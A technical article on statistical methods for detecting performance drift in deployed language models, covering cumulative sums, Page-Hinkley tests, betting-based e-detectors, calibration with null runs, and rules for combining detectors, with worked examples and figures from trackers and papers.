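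Hourly checks of 25 models over two windows make 1,200 tests a day. If the p-value were the only condition, up to 12 would be positive each day by chance, mostly in clusters because neighbouring windows share data. The 12-point minimum removes many of these. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports a replay in which the canary detected 22 out of 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours. Based on that result, the true detection rate for such falls is probably at least 87%. But a 50-point fall is about four times the minimum, so the replay doesn't show how well the canary detects smaller ones.

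Every hour, the tracker also searches the coding scores for steps. It compares the last 3, 5 and 10 runs with the same number of runs before them. It counts a difference as a step if the score moved by more than 5 points and a Mann-Whitney test gives p below 0.05, or if the score moved by more than 8 points and the intervals don't overlap. It records a change point if two of the three window sizes agree or if any step reaches 15 points.

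The smallest window, which compares three runs with three, can hardly contribute alarms through the Mann-Whitney test. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value in an exact test is 2/20 = 0.10. A normal approximation without the usual continuity correction would give 0.0495, just under the limit, so whether this window can ever raise an alarm depends on the software.

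The tracker uses these change points only for its own investigations, because they also appear when a model alternates between passing and failing a single task. Its database held 1,635 change points and incidents in November 2026, excluding retracted incidents. Of these, 1,145 were change points from before 13 September. Most of the other 490 presumably date from the next eight weeks, which would be eight or nine a day.

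### Checking the simulated table

AI Stupid Level tested its Page-Hinkley detector on simulated series, some unchanged and some with a lasting drop of known size. Each detection figure comes from 400 repetitions. The table shows the share of drops the detector caught within 30 days and, in brackets, the median delay in days.

| Day-to-day noise (standard deviation) | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 8-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms |
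|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% (18) | 100% (8) | 100% (4) | 100% (3) | 0 in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% (15) | 100% (7) | 100% (4) | 100% (3) | 1 per 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% (11) | 98% (5) | 99% (3) | 99% (2) | 1 per 180 days |

Siegmund's approximation gives an independent check of the false-alarm column. At a noise level of 3 points, the slack of 1 and threshold of 30 correspond to k = 1/3 and h = 10. Then b = 11.166 and 2kb = 7.44, so the run length is (e^7.44 − 7.44 − 1)/(2/9), or about 7,700 days. At 5 points, k is 0.2, h is 6 and the run length is about 170 days. At 1.5 points, the run length is about two trillion days, so we would expect no false alarms in 44,000 days.

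The 170 days agree well with the reported 180, but 7,700 is much longer than 4,400. The formula assumes a known mean, but using a running mean instead can't explain the gap if the readings are independent and normal. The difference between reading t and the mean of the first t readings has a variance of σ²(t − 1)/t, slightly less than σ², and these differences are independent. A running mean that includes the current reading therefore reduces sensitivity after a change but doesn't add false alarms. This makes Page-Hinkley less prone to false alarms than a fixed baseline estimated from the same few readings.

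Chance could explain the gap. If the row for 3 points also covers 44,000 days, one false alarm per 4,400 days is only ten alarms, a count compatible with a true run length of about 2,400 to 9,200 days. A difference between the simulated rule and the formula could also contribute. For example, the tracker also issues an alert when a model is measurably below its own 28-day baseline. If the simulation included that rule, it would add alarms.

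The delays in the table also depend on how long the model was stable before the drop. Without noise, a 3-point drop after 100 stable days pushes the total past the threshold on day 18, as in the top row. After 30 stable days, this happens on day 27. After 20, the running mean falls so quickly that the total peaks at 25 points, and the detector never raises an alarm. If the drop comes just after the detector's tenth result, the total peaks at 12 points. A 5-point drop at that stage does trigger an alarm, but on day 16 instead of day 8.

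In the noisiest row, some of the detections must be false alarms that happened to follow the drop. At a rate of one false alarm per 180 days, up to 15% of 30-day windows contain one. These false alarms also help explain why the median delay is shortest in that row.

AI Stupid Level says the detector will miss lasting drops of about 2 points or less and is designed to miss one-day drops of any size. But under the published formula, a one-day drop of just over 31 points would immediately set off the coding and reasoning detectors.

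The analyst needs to know how noisy the scores really are to use the table. From 16 to 22 September 2026, the median model's reasoning scores varied by 2.0 points from day to day. On tool use, measured over nine days, the median was 3.9 points, and individual models ranged from 2.1 to 7.2. A noise estimate from seven to nine readings has a relative error of 25% to 29%, so some of that range is probably due to chance.

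The noisiest models cause most of the fleet's false alarms. With noise of 3.9 points, the 30-point threshold would give one model a false alarm about every 670 days, or about one a month across 25 models. With noise of 7.2 points, a single model would have one every 50 days. The tracker's estimate of about two a month across the fleet led to the stricter rule for tool use. In the tracker's simulations, that rule reduced false alarms to about one every three to four months. It still caught 96% of 5-point drops within 30 days, with a median delay of 15 days, but fewer than half of 3-point drops.

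All these calculations treat the days as independent. If neighbouring daily scores had a correlation of 0.3, the run length at 3 points of noise would fall from 7,700 days to roughly 500. Together, 75 such detectors would then raise a false alarm about once a week instead of about once every 100 days.

On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level listed all 75 detectors as armed and none as having raised an alarm. According to its list of limitations, the detectors had been armed only since early October. Both a good detector and an insensitive one would produce a month without alarms.

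All of the performance figures come from AI Stupid Level, which sells subscriptions that include the drift monitor but takes no money from AI providers. The company keeps its backend private because providers optimised against the tasks when they were public. The backend contains the tasks and scoring code and also runs the simulation, but anyone can rebuild the detector from the published constants.

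### The 492 withdrawn incidents

AI Stupid Level's earlier rules were much worse. In September 2026, it audited its alarm history and withdrew 492 incidents.

The canary had produced 446 of them. Until 13 September, it raised an incident whenever the 24-hour mean fell by 10%, without testing whether chance could explain the fall. An example with invented figures shows how weak this rule is. At the present 96 attempts a day, a model that passes 80% has a standard error of 4.1 points in its daily mean. A 10% fall is 8 points, or about two standard errors, and happens by chance on about 2.5% of days. Across 25 models, that is four or five false incidents a week.

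The old canary also cut off answers at 500 tokens, compared with 4,000 now. A model that began to write longer answers could have hit the limit and lost points, even if its answers were as good as before.

The other 46 were provider-wide incidents, from a series that mixed the three suites even though their scores are on different scales. If a model scored 85 on coding and 65 on reasoning, a change in the mix of suites could move the series by several points while both scores stayed the same. The 1,145 older change points came from the same series. The company keeps the withdrawn incidents in its records, flagged, but leaves them out of its published counts.

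### Thresholds moved from one model to another

Şenol tested two cumulative sums by moving them from GPT-4o-mini to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One tracked accuracy, and the other tracked coherence, meaning how rarely one step of the model's reasoning contradicted the step before. A monitor can measure coherence without knowing the right answer. In the test conversations, the model saw a verified summary of the task instead of its own earlier replies, so its accuracy didn't collapse before the test began.

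For each model, the questions became harder at a planned point in 18 conversations and stayed equally difficult throughout 12. The accuracy detector caught 13 of the 18 changes with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Llama and 15 with Gemma, but with Llama it also gave the 3 false alarms mentioned earlier. The coherence detector gave only one false alarm, with Llama, but it caught only 5 changes with GPT-4o-mini, 5 with Llama and 8 with Gemma.

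Şenol designed this test after seeing the results of his original monitor, which could not raise an alarm before turn 40. On 20-turn averages of accuracy, that monitor's cumulative sum caught 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 changed conversations and 6 of the 12 unchanged ones with Llama, and in 16 and 3 with Gemma. For Llama, those rates are 61% and 50%, so the threshold hardly distinguished changed conversations from unchanged ones. The study's ADWIN detector raised no alarms because it was faulty, which could easily have been mistaken for a perfect false-alarm record.

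Even if a detector works, a few conversations without an alarm are weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. If n unchanged series produce no alarm, the chance of a false alarm per series could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This limit is 22% for 12 conversations and 78% for 2. Showing that the chance is below 5% requires 59 series without a false alarm.

The conversations were also too short to reveal small changes. If accuracy starts at 80% and the window holds 20 answers, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 24 percentage points. If the monitor tests after each of 67 turns and divides the 5% among them, the smallest drop it can detect at that rate grows to 38 points. Combining six conversations at each turn would reduce this to 15 points, and combining 18 would reduce it to 9, because the noise is inversely proportional to the square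 root of the number of answers. This is often the easiest improvement, since most API users can run the same probes in several sessions at once.

### Five detectors under continuous monitoring

A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among all the tests. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software library, recommends it as a conservative way to limit the chance of any false positive when one monitor tests many features.

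*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, examined false alarms under continuous monitoring, with and without this correction. It compared the Population Stability Index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with three methods that can compare many features at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the averages of two samples after a flexible transformation. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the difference between the samples' probability densities, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the samples apart.

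The Population Stability Index gave frequent false alarms with small batches but improved substantially once batches exceeded about 200 samples. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD and LSDD fluctuated at every batch size, but they were more reliable than the index when data were scarce.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the index's false-alarm rate depends on batch size. With ten categories, a large reference sample and no change, the index multiplied by the batch size approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so doubling the batch size halves the noise in the index. If an analyst treats values above 0.1 as drift, about 35% of unchanged batches of 100 answers exceed the limit, but fewer than 2% of unchanged batches of 200 do.

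The Bonferroni correction reduced false positives in the study, but often made the tests miss real changes. This loss of sensitivity grows with the number of tests. Suppose one test at the 5% level detects a certain shift 80% of the time. With 75 series, the correction lowers the level for each to 0.067%, and the same test detects the same shift only 27% of the time. Restoring the original 80% takes about 2.3 times as many probes per series.

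The correction also covers only one round of tests. If the analyst runs the tests every day, the fleet still has up to a 5% chance of at least one false alarm each day, which averages out to as many as 18 days a year with false alarms. Dividing the error rate again by 365 would cover a full year, but the tests would then miss even more real changes.

### A calibration procedure

The procedure starts with null runs on the same schedule as the real monitor. Sixty daily runs are enough for a usable estimate of sigma, but far too few to observe a false alarm that should occur once in several hundred runs. The analyst can build longer series by drawing blocks of consecutive days from the record at random, allowing repeats, and joining them until the detector raises an alarm. With seven-day blocks, the record contains 54 overlapping blocks to draw from. The average length of many such series estimates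 the detector's average run length.

The blocks preserve most of the autocorrelation. Only one pair of neighbouring readings in seven spans a join, so a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours falls to an average of about 0.26 in the replayed series. Shuffling single days would remove the autocorrelation and make the run length look much too long. Each replay should also include the detector's own baseline period, so that errors from a short baseline affect the result as they would in practice.

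The replay should continue until it has produced at least 100 alarms, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Ten alarms, as in the AI Stupid Level row with the puzzling gap, give an error of about 30%. More replays can't correct an unrepresentative record, though. If the 60 null runs were less variable than usual, the replay will overstate the run length. The replay also can't include any kind of disturbance that didn't occur during those 60 days.

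Running a detector on fresh data with no drift can test its calculated false-alarm rate. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a page in the documentation of the Python library glide-py, applies two monitors to 50 simulated weekly batches with no drift. One such stream provides little evidence about the false-alarm rate, since even a stream with no alarms is compatible with a false-alarm chance of up to 95%. A companion page, *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, therefore repeats the simulation over many random seeds to measure both false alarms and detection.

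Next, the analyst adds changes of known size to the replayed series, such as lasting shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 sigma, and records the share detected within a fixed time and the median delay. The shifts should begin at different dates, because a detector with a running mean is weakest early on. For pass-or-fail probes, turning some passes into failures is better than subtracting points, because it keeps the scores in their possible range. A few changes to the model itself, such as serving a quantized version of a self-hosted model, test the probes and the judge as well as the detector.

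Seldon points out that judging detectors only by how short their delay is would favour one that raises alarms constantly. The analyst should therefore publish the delay and the run length together, for one series and for the whole fleet. For example, with a threshold of 6 and k = 0.5, independent normal readings would give one false alarm per series in about 1,290 days, one every 17 days across 75 series, and a delay of 12 days after a one-sigma shift. The analyst should also report the number of null runs, because it limits the precision of these figures. If the judge or the set of probes changes, or a new model version is noisier, the analyst should repeat the null runs before relying on the old threshold.

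## Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

Besides a detector's run length, an analyst may want to know how strong today's evidence of drift is. An ordinary p-value isn't a valid measure of that strength if the analyst has been testing every day.

Suppose the analyst knows the baseline mean and standard deviation, and each morning tests the average of all the readings so far at the 5% level. If the readings are independent and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25% after 20 days, 37% after 100 and 46% after a year, and it keeps rising towards 100%. By day 1,000, 90% of the data are newer than day 100, so the test has had almost a fresh chance to raise a false alarm, and it gets another by day 10,000. A Bonferroni correction prevents this only if the analyst decides in advance how many tests to run.

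Separate weekly tests have a similar problem, as a simulation from glide-py shows. A chatbot's hallucination rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, but in four of them the weekly confidence interval lay entirely above the 30% limit. The library's monitor, which allows for repeated checking, raised no alarm. In a second simulation, the rate passed 30% in week 18, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The monitor detected this drift slowly because it tests the average of all the weeks so far, and the good early weeks held that average down. It used a lenient setting that allowed up to a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

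### Betting against "no change"

Tests that allow for unlimited checking usually rest on an imaginary game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new reading before seeing it. The rules make every bet fair, or worse than fair, if the model hasn't changed. If B(t) is the factor by which bet t multiplies the wealth, then

W(t) = W(t−1) × B(t), where B(t) averages at most 1, given all earlier readings, if nothing has changed

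The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. Jean Ville published the key result in 1939. For an unchanged model,

probability that W(t) ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

In a fair game, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise a bettor who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible. The analyst can therefore check the wealth every hour, stop whenever it looks convincing, or extend the test after a near miss, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole test is still at most 5%.

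For example, suppose an analyst sends each probe to a live model and to a saved copy of it, and keeps only the probes that one refuses and the other answers. If the live model hasn't changed, either one is equally likely to be the one that refuses. The analyst suspects that the live model now refuses more, so they multiply the wealth by 1.6 when it refuses and by 0.4 when the copy does. These factors average 1 if the live model hasn't changed.

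Suppose the live model refuses the first two of these probes, the copy refuses the third, the live model the next four, the copy the eighth, and the live model the next five. The wealth rises to 2.56, falls to 1.02, rises to 6.71, falls to 2.68 and rises to 28.1. It passes 20 at the thirteenth probe, so the analyst rejects "no change" at the 5% level.

The reciprocal of the wealth, here 1/28.1 or 3.6%, works as a p-value that is valid whenever the analyst stops. An ordinary one-sided test of 11 refusals out of 13 gives 1.1%, but that figure is valid only if the analyst had planned to stop at 13. The first p-value is larger because it allows for stopping at any point.

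The size of the bets affects the speed of detection but not the false-alarm guarantee. If the live model is the one that refuses in 80% of these cases, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.193 per probe on average, so the wealth takes about 16 probes to reach 20. If the true share is 60%, these bets are too large and the wealth tends to shrink. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, it would reach 20 in about 150 probes. An analyst who doesn't know the size of the change can put half the initial stake on each pair of factors. The total is still a fair game, and in the 60% case splitting the stake adds only about 35 probes.

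### Restarting the bets

A single game is slow to detect a late change, as is a cumulative sum without resets. With factors of 1.6 and 0.4, 100 probes from an unchanged model typically reduce the wealth to about two ten-billionths. If the live model's share of the refusals then rises to 80%, the wealth will take about 130 more probes to reach 20, compared with 16 if the game had started at the change.

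*E-detectors* solves this by starting a new game with a fresh stake of 1 at every reading. The analyst can monitor the total wealth of all the games, which needs only one calculation per reading:

M(t) = B(t) × (M(t−1) + 1), starting from M(0) = 0

Alternatively, the analyst can monitor only the richest game:

C(t) = B(t) × max(C(t−1), 1)

Taking logarithms shows that this second version is a cumulative sum: ln C(t) = ln B(t) + max(ln C(t−1), 0). If B(t) is the likelihood ratio of the reading, this is Page's rule, except that Page applies the floor at zero after adding ln B(t), which doesn't change the date of the alarm.

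The guarantee is now a minimum average run length, meaning the average number of readings before a false alarm. The analyst stakes one unit per reading, and fair bets can't raise the expected total above the amount staked. The alarm sounds only when the total reaches 1/α, so the average run length must be at least 1/α. A threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings.

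For the cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5, designed to catch a one-sigma rise, the threshold corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or 148. The general guarantee is therefore an average of at least 148 readings before a false alarm, while Siegmund's formula gives 938. To guarantee 938, the analyst would have to raise h to 6.84, which would increase the delay after a one-sigma shift from about 10 readings to 14.

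The general guarantee is more useful when the analyst can't describe the distribution of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1 with a baseline mean of at most m, a bet of 1 + λ(x − m) is fair whatever the distribution's shape, provided λ is small enough to keep the wealth positive. The basketball example in *E-detectors* required only that the team's average margin was at most −1 point before the change and that no game's margin exceeded 80. But the baseline mean must stay at or below m given everything seen so far, and correlated scores can break this condition.

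New stakes are added continually, so the total will eventually cross any threshold by chance. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains why no detector can offer both kinds of guarantee. A detector with a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm has an infinite average run length, because a finite one would mean that a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

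They also prove that their restarted detectors are unlikely to raise a false alarm early. If the guaranteed run length is γ, the chance of a false alarm in the first m readings is at most m/γ. For γ = 370, the chance in the first 20 days is at most 5.4%. This bound rules out the detector described earlier, which averaged 370 days but raised half its false alarms on day 20.

For a lifetime guarantee, an analyst can shrink the stakes so that their sum never exceeds 1, for example by setting the stake at reading t to 1/(t(t+1)). A game that starts at reading 365 then begins with 1/133,590 and has to grow 2.7 million-fold to reach 20. In the refusal example with an 80% share, that takes about 77 probes, compared with 36 for full stakes and a threshold of 1,000. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Even so, in a simulation by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas with a 1.2-sigma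 shift, restarting with shrinking stakes made the median delay up to about 350 times shorter than in a single game, with the largest gain for the latest changes.

### Auditing a model against its baseline

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR 2025 conference, turned betting into a test for language models. An auditor sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one. A scoring function rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, which has learned from earlier prompts what distinguishes the two models' scores, then bets on the new pair of scores, b and b′:

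B = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

If the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the bet is fair. The auditor can ignore small differences by setting a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable gap in average φ between the two models under any network of the permitted kind. If the true gap is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. New scores are added to the network's training data only after it has bet on them, so it never bets on data it has already trained on.

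Richter and colleagues first tested for any change (ε = 0). They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and compared the versions' toxicity scores with those of the original models. For Llama 3, the test detected the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. With 24 repeats, that means at most one false positive per model, which is weak evidence on its own, but Ville's inequality already guarantees the limit.

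The units of ε have no everyday meaning, so the researchers set it by measuring changes that an auditor might accept. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038. With ε set to that tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic version, trained on code description, stereotype detection and sentence changes, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

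Detection became rarer as the tolerance ε approached a version's true distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 runs were positive at tolerances where the test should not have flagged a difference. If the false-positive rate were 5%, three or more of 24 runs would be positive about 12% of the time, so this could easily be chance.

For translation, they set ε at 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompts. The examples raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all 32 runs.

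The test suits a single audit better than months of monitoring. With ε at 0.0072, the wealth halves about every 96 prompts even with no bets, so the test would be slow to detect a late change, as in any single long game. Restarting the bets would fix this. The auditor also needs continued access to the baseline model and a good scoring function. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which change behaviour only on rare inputs.

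### Betting without a second model

Often an analyst has only one stream of text and doesn't know what might change in it. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (October 2026), Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues replace the baseline model with a calibration set, a small sample from before monitoring began.

At each step, the method estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell the earlier items from the later ones. The bet is that the next item will look more like the later group than the calibration items do:

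B(t) = 1 + 0.5 × (the new item's classifier score − the average score of the calibration items)

The wealth then follows the restarted formula M(t). The classifier can change at every step as long as it never trains on the calibration set. The run-length guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, but in simulations 30 items were enough to keep the average run length near or above its target.

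That average may hide large differences between calibration sets. Suppose a fixed classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the mean of 30 calibration scores has a standard error of 0.04. If that mean is 0.04 too low, each bet gains about 2% on average even when nothing has changed. With a target of 1,000 readings, the expected total would reach 1,000 after about 150 readings. Other calibration sets have means that are too high, which lengthens the average.

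Zhou and colleagues compared classifiers based on embeddings with classifiers based on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini proposed as the data arrived. They also tested an average of the two detectors. In a test on restaurant reviews, where the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%, the question-based detector caught the change fastest among the practical methods. It found questions such as whether the review mentions the atmosphere. A fixed detector that already had a description of the correct topic was surprisingly slow. In two tests on bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the averaged detector was fastest and the question-based one second.

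The third dataset came from an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the model in February 2026, and all the adaptive detectors found the change faster than the fixed ones. Here embeddings did better than questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped identify what had changed, showing that clinicians were removing unnecessary material from the drafts less often, which matched what rheumatologists reported.

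These experiments do not test how the method copes with ordinary variation over time, because the researchers built every stream by drawing items at random from one pool before the change and another after it, which removed any correlation between neighbouring items. A live stream of notes could also change because clinicians edit differently or see different patients. Zhou and colleagues add that the guarantee would fail if the language model answering the yes-or-no questions drifted.

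### When unchanged streams set off the test

Many betting tests assume exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Independent scores from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. In a conformal test martingale, the bettor ranks each new score among the earlier ones and calculates p, roughly the share at least as high. If the scores are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p, which is at least 5 for a score in the top 1% and 0.5 for the lowest score so far.

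Correlated scores give the bettor an unfair advantage. Suppose a model refuses half of the borderline probes it receives, but each result matches the previous one 65% of the time, an autocorrelation of 0.3. A bettor always bets on a repeat, and their wealth is multiplied by 1.3 after a win and 0.7 after a loss. This would be a fair game if the results were independent, but with this correlation the wealth typically grows by 4.7% per probe and reaches 20 after about 66 probes, even though the model hasn't changed.

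*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, August 2026) measured how often a conformal test martingale raises an alarm on synthetic and real data. The study used time-series forecasting models, not language models. A small program corrected the forecasts as the true values arrived, and a martingale on the errors was used to decide when the program should adapt faster. On exchangeable synthetic scores, the test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real streams, including weather, electricity and traffic data, it raised one in all 135 runs. With α at 5%, Ville's inequality would allow about 7 if the scores were exchangeable.

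"Clean" in their study means only that the researchers had added no errors to the data, so real changes in the weather or traffic could account for some alarms. But the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data with no drift, so real change can't be the whole explanation. E-detectors did no better when Han and Qu replayed the real streams through them. Even with a threshold of 100,000, the detectors raised an alarm in every run. The system's response to alarms also made one brief error in the weather forecasts 12 times as large.

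In a follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (October 2026) isolated one cause. Each forecast covered 96 time steps and the system issued a new one at every step, so neighbouring scores shared 95 of their 96 true values. In a simulation with a perfect, unchanging scorer, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee. On the real streams, the same spacing cut the share of series with an alarm from about 65% to 4%, though the guarantee isn't proven for those streams.

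The monitor's own learning also caused alarms. In simulations where the system was still estimating its noise level when monitoring began, all 60 runs raised alarms in each of 11 versions. With the noise level fixed, only 1 to 3 runs did. Fixing it didn't help on the real streams, where the original forecasting models' errors set off the test even without the correcting program.

Daily probes with new answers don't overlap in this way, so the 135 alarms are weak evidence of how often such a monitor would fail. But some language-model scores do overlap, such as the hourly statistic S in log-probability tracking. An analyst who applied a betting test to S could expect the same kind of failure.

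### Repairs and what they fix

Randomising the order of the probes removes correlation caused by the order, such as the similarity between neighbouring scores when every round runs topic by topic. After shuffling, the scores within a round are exchangeable as long as the model and server stay the same during it. Shuffling doesn't remove the correlation caused by a server that is slow all day. In that case the analyst should treat each day's total as one reading and, if the totals are still correlated, space them out. With the day-to-day correlation of 0.3 used earlier, readings three days apart have a correlation of only 0.027, but using only every third day slows detection.

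A concurrent reference model, as in the earlier refusal example, controls for problems that affect both models, such as a slow server or a drifting judge. If the live model and the saved copy are the same and run under the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the one that refuses, even on a bad day, so the bet is fair even if the days are correlated. The analyst should also randomise which of the two receives each probe first. Fairness is guaranteed only if the reference is the same model. With a different model, like the self-hosted control suggested earlier, the gap between the two may vary from day to day, so the bets are not guaranteed to be fair. The comparison will also miss any fault that changes both models equally.

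The reference must also stay fixed. In the follow-up by Han and colleagues, the correcting program adapted to lasting changes, which kept its monitor from detecting them. An e-detector raised an alarm within 960 steps of an artificial shift in 28 of 45 runs when it used the original model's errors, but in none when it used the corrected model's errors. It raised no alarms in the matching runs without the shift.

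Null runs can show that the scores aren't exchangeable, but can't correct this. Han and Qu recommend making null runs as long as the monitor's planned use and publishing the number of alarms. If there are too many alarms, raising the threshold may only delay them, because correlated scores can make the test's wealth grow exponentially. Null runs can also miss a failure of exchangeability, because a self-hosted model on a quiet server won't reproduce the problems a busy API sometimes has.

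## Combining detectors and confirming an alarm

The simplest way to combine several detectors on one series is to act when any of them raises an alarm. If a z-score rule gives a false alarm once in 370 readings on average and a two-sided cumulative sum gives one in 465, together they give at most 1/370 + 1/465 = 0.0049 false alarms per reading, or one in about 206. Maghsoodloo adds the rates of two one-sided sums in the same way. The combined rate can be lower when the detectors react to the same readings, because one unusual reading can set off both.

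At the other extreme, the analyst acts only when every detector agrees. A majority vote lies between the two. The table applies all three rules to noise-free series like those in the earlier comparison of a z-score rule, a cumulative sum and a segmentation. Day 1 is the first day of the departure.

| Change | Any detector | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day spike of 4.2 sigma | Day 1 | No alarm | No alarm |
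| Lasting step of 1 sigma | Day 10 | Day 11 | No alarm |
| Slope of 0.1 sigma a day | Day 15 | Day 15 | Day 31 |
| Lasting step of 4 sigma | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 2 |

Requiring all detectors to agree makes false alarms much rarer, but it delays the alarm until the slowest one fires and misses the spike entirely. With ordinary noise, the z-score rule would eventually flag a reading after the one-sigma step, but this would take about 44 days on average. The analyst would then have to decide how long each alarm counts toward agreement, since a z-score alarm often lasts one day.

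The majority vote does well here partly because two of the three detectors suit lasting changes. A majority vote among two z-score rules and one cumulative sum would catch spikes but miss small steps.

Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) monitored the servers behind an automated parking service and raised an alarm only when three detectors agreed (*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*). They recorded processor and memory use once a second and ran three tests on the data: a Page-Hinkley test, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and a test that counts readings with an unusual combination of features. After a software update at second 2,000, all three first agreed at second 2,600. The researchers accepted this ten-minute delay because a false alarm could disrupt the system's training, while a short wait did little harm.

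The study covers only one update and doesn't report a false-alarm rate. In the series it describes in detail, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was already 0.1475 before the update, just under its limit of 0.15, so that detector may have added little protection against false alarms.

### Lucas's combined scheme

In 1982, Lucas described combining a cumulative sum with Shewhart limits on single readings, so that either can raise the alarm. Lucas found that this performed about as well as the parabolic cumulative sum, a more complicated design that has to store several past readings.

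The SAS documentation page *XCHART Statement* gives average run lengths for a CUSUM combined with a three-sigma limit, set to detect only rises, with k = 0.5 and h = 3. This chart averages 111.1 readings before a false alarm and 6.32 readings to detect a one-sigma shift. By Siegmund's formula, the CUSUM alone would average about 119 readings before a false alarm and 6.36 to detect the shift. Adding the limit therefore causes few extra false alarms, but it barely speeds up detection of a shift this small.

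The benefit appears when shifts are large. The next table compares three detectors that each give about one false alarm in 370 readings. In the combined scheme, each part gives false alarms at half that rate, about one in 740 readings. The delays in the last row are upper limits, taken from whichever part is faster.

| Detector | 1-sigma shift | 2-sigma shift | 4-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of 3 sigma | 44 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
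| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Limits of 3.2 sigma and a sum with h = 5.45 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The combined scheme detects a one-sigma shift about one reading later than the sum alone, but detects a four-sigma shift 0.7 readings sooner. With weekly probes, 0.7 readings is about five days, which could matter if the model has failed badly.

Adding alarm rules to a detector doesn't necessarily help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* examines cumulative sums with supplementary alarm rules, such as two out of three consecutive values beyond a lower limit. It found no convincing reason to prefer these versions to the plain cumulative sum when all had the same run length of 168.

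Morais and Pacheco, in *Combined CUSUM–Shewhart Schemes for Binomial Data*, adapt the combined scheme to counts, which suits pass-or-fail probes. In the earlier example with 200 harmful requests per round and a 1% compliance rate, a cumulative sum that starts at zero needs 13 harmful answers in one round to reach its threshold of 6.9 and raise an alarm. Adding an alarm for any single round with nine or more harmful answers would catch counts of 9 to 12 immediately. An unchanged model reaches nine in only about one round in 4,700, so the guaranteed run length falls from about 990 rounds to about 820.

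### Why agreement is weak confirmation

The false-alarm rates of two detectors can be multiplied only if the detectors are independent. In the SAS example, the sum has a false-alarm rate of one in 119 and the upper three-sigma limit has a rate of one in 741. If they were independent, both would give a false alarm on the same reading only once in about 88,000 readings.

The published run length shows how inaccurate this is. The two separate rates add up to more than the combined rate of one in 111.1. The difference, about one in 1,300, is a rough estimate of how often one run of chance readings is enough to set off both detectors. Their alarms overlap because any reading above three sigma adds at least 2.5 to a sum whose threshold is 3.

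A third detector on the same scores would also be affected by any error in them. To confirm an alarm independently, the analyst has to replace whatever might have caused the error. New answers to the same probes test whether the first answers were unusual by chance, but not whether the judge has changed. Having a second judge grade the old answers can test for a change in the judge, but it doesn't remove the sampling error in those answers. New probes help show whether the change extends beyond the original questions.

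### Combining p-values and e-values

Alarms are yes-or-no decisions, so combining them discards how strong the evidence was. If each detector gives a valid p-value, the analyst can combine those instead. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and is valid however the tests depend on one another. With p-values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, the result is 0.06, just above the 0.05 threshold.

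Fisher's method gives some weight to every p-value. For K tests, it calculates

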